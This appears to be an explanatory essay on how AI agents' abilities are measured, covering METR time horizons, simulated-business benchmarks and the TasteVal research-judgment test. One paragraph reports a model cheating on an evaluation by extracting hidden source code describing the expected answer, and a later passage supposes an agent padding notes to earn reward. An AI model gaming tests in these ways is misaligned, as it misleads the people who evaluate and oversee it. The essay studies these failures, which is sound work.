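METR's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a task takes humans when METR predicts an agent will succeed at it half the time. To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then runs the agent on the tasks, checks the results for cheating, fits a logistic curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,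 and a program can check the answers.

A long METR horizon is evidence that an agent can sustain a complicated piece of work, but only indirect evidence that it would run a shop well for a year. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent can judge consequences. A 40-hour programming task may contain no decision whose effects appear a month later, whereas the supplier deal takes minutes to sign and about five months to pay for itself.

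The measurements become less certain as agents improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set contained only 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that test set.

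Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the growth rate wrong as well.

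Cheating can affect a result even more. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had run in the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with a skill it hadn't used, but it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so counting them as failures could understate its ability.

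In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A week is about a fiftieth of a working year, so a forecast for year-long tasks depends mostly on the assumed shape of the growth curve.

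### Beyond tasks that a program can check

METR's tasks are self-contained, while much real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new employee or outside contractor. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked particular parts of it.

The November tests included some work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks done by employees of the research group Epoch AI. None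 met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two models that lead its index of general capability.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete with 80 per cent success. For the same models, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times the figure OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. Naam's other ratios imply that the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

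These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in capability. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general capability index instead of measuring them. Some internal tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks at every length are impossible, because the agent lacks a password or the request makes no sense, even a very capable agent can't reach 80 per cent success, so its 80 per cent horizon is zero. Still, Hong's result and METR's comparison suggest that a score on clean tasks overstates what an agent can do with ordinary work.

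### Simulated businesses

In a simulated business, early decisions about stock and suppliers affect the money available months later, a kind of dependence that METR's tasks mostly leave out. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for a single human tester. But its worst run made no sales and ended at $476, below the $500 it started with. Agents misunderstood delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck sending repetitive messages, and these failures had no clear connection to when their memory filled up.

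Today's agents earn far more in the successor, where GPT-6 Astra averages about $15,500. An agent there that only paid the $2 daily fee would use up its $500 after 250 days and go bankrupt about eleven days later. Surviving the first eight months is therefore weak evidence of competence, though an agent that spends heavily can fail sooner.

Early balances can also rank agents wrongly when some of them break down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, about four-fifths of the way through its runs, and a balance taken before then would have given little warning. Suppose one agent earns $30 a day but has a 0.5 per cent chance each day of stopping for good, while another earns a steady $20:

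| Length of test | Average earnings, fast agent | Average earnings, steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $838 | $600 |
| 175 days | $3,504 | $3,500 |
| 365 days | $5,037 | $7,300 |

On average, the worse agent scores higher on any test shorter than about 175 days. The developer can learn more from a short test by recording breakdowns separately. By day 30, about 14 per cent of the fast agent's runs will have stopped. If the risk stays constant, the developer can predict from those breakdowns that most of its runs will stop before the end of the year.

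*YC-Bench*, the simulated startup, tested twelve models, and only three regularly finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000. The strongest predictor of success was how much a model used its notes, which suggests note use as another useful early measure. Good notes help an agent avoid dishonest clients, who accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies.

Note-taking might still be a poor target for training. Better models may take more notes without the notes being what makes them better, just as patients with healthier hearts had fewer extra beats. An agent rewarded for writing notes could fill them with useless details. To test whether the notes help, a developer would have to randomly assign runs of the same model to take more or fewer notes, then compare the final balances.

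### A test of research judgment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models choose good experiments. Each of the eight tasks was a fixed AI research problem, such as selecting data for training a language model. The design separates judgment from programming skill by having the model being tested decide what to try and how to interpret the results, while a second model, the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code.

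Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU and up to 120 hours of clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If an expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model received a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

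The trend depended heavily on the measure used. The multiplier for speed has doubled every 3 months since December 2025. The quality of the final result relative to the expert's, regardless of time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated. Reaching an expert's score sooner therefore doesn't mean going on to a much better one. Models have also improved at using the later hours. After hour 30, 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their test score, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

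In the main tests, models received an accurate score for each attempt, usually in less than ten minutes, which real research seldom provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had been able to see the score, so the lower figures may also understate how well the models compare with people who can't.

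In the transcripts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds, a weakness that could matter more over a longer project. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Over a few days, chasing a lucky result wastes a few GPU-hours, but a research group that built on such a result could lose months.

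TasteVal covers at most five days, and feedback on each choice arrives within hours. It also supplies the problem, so it can't test whether a model would choose one worth working on. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the experts', so the test may leave too little time for invention. A model's multiplier is good evidence of how efficiently it can improve a measurable result within a week. To learn whether it can choose a research direction that proves worthwhile after a year, someone would have to let several models choose directions, fund the work and compare the results.
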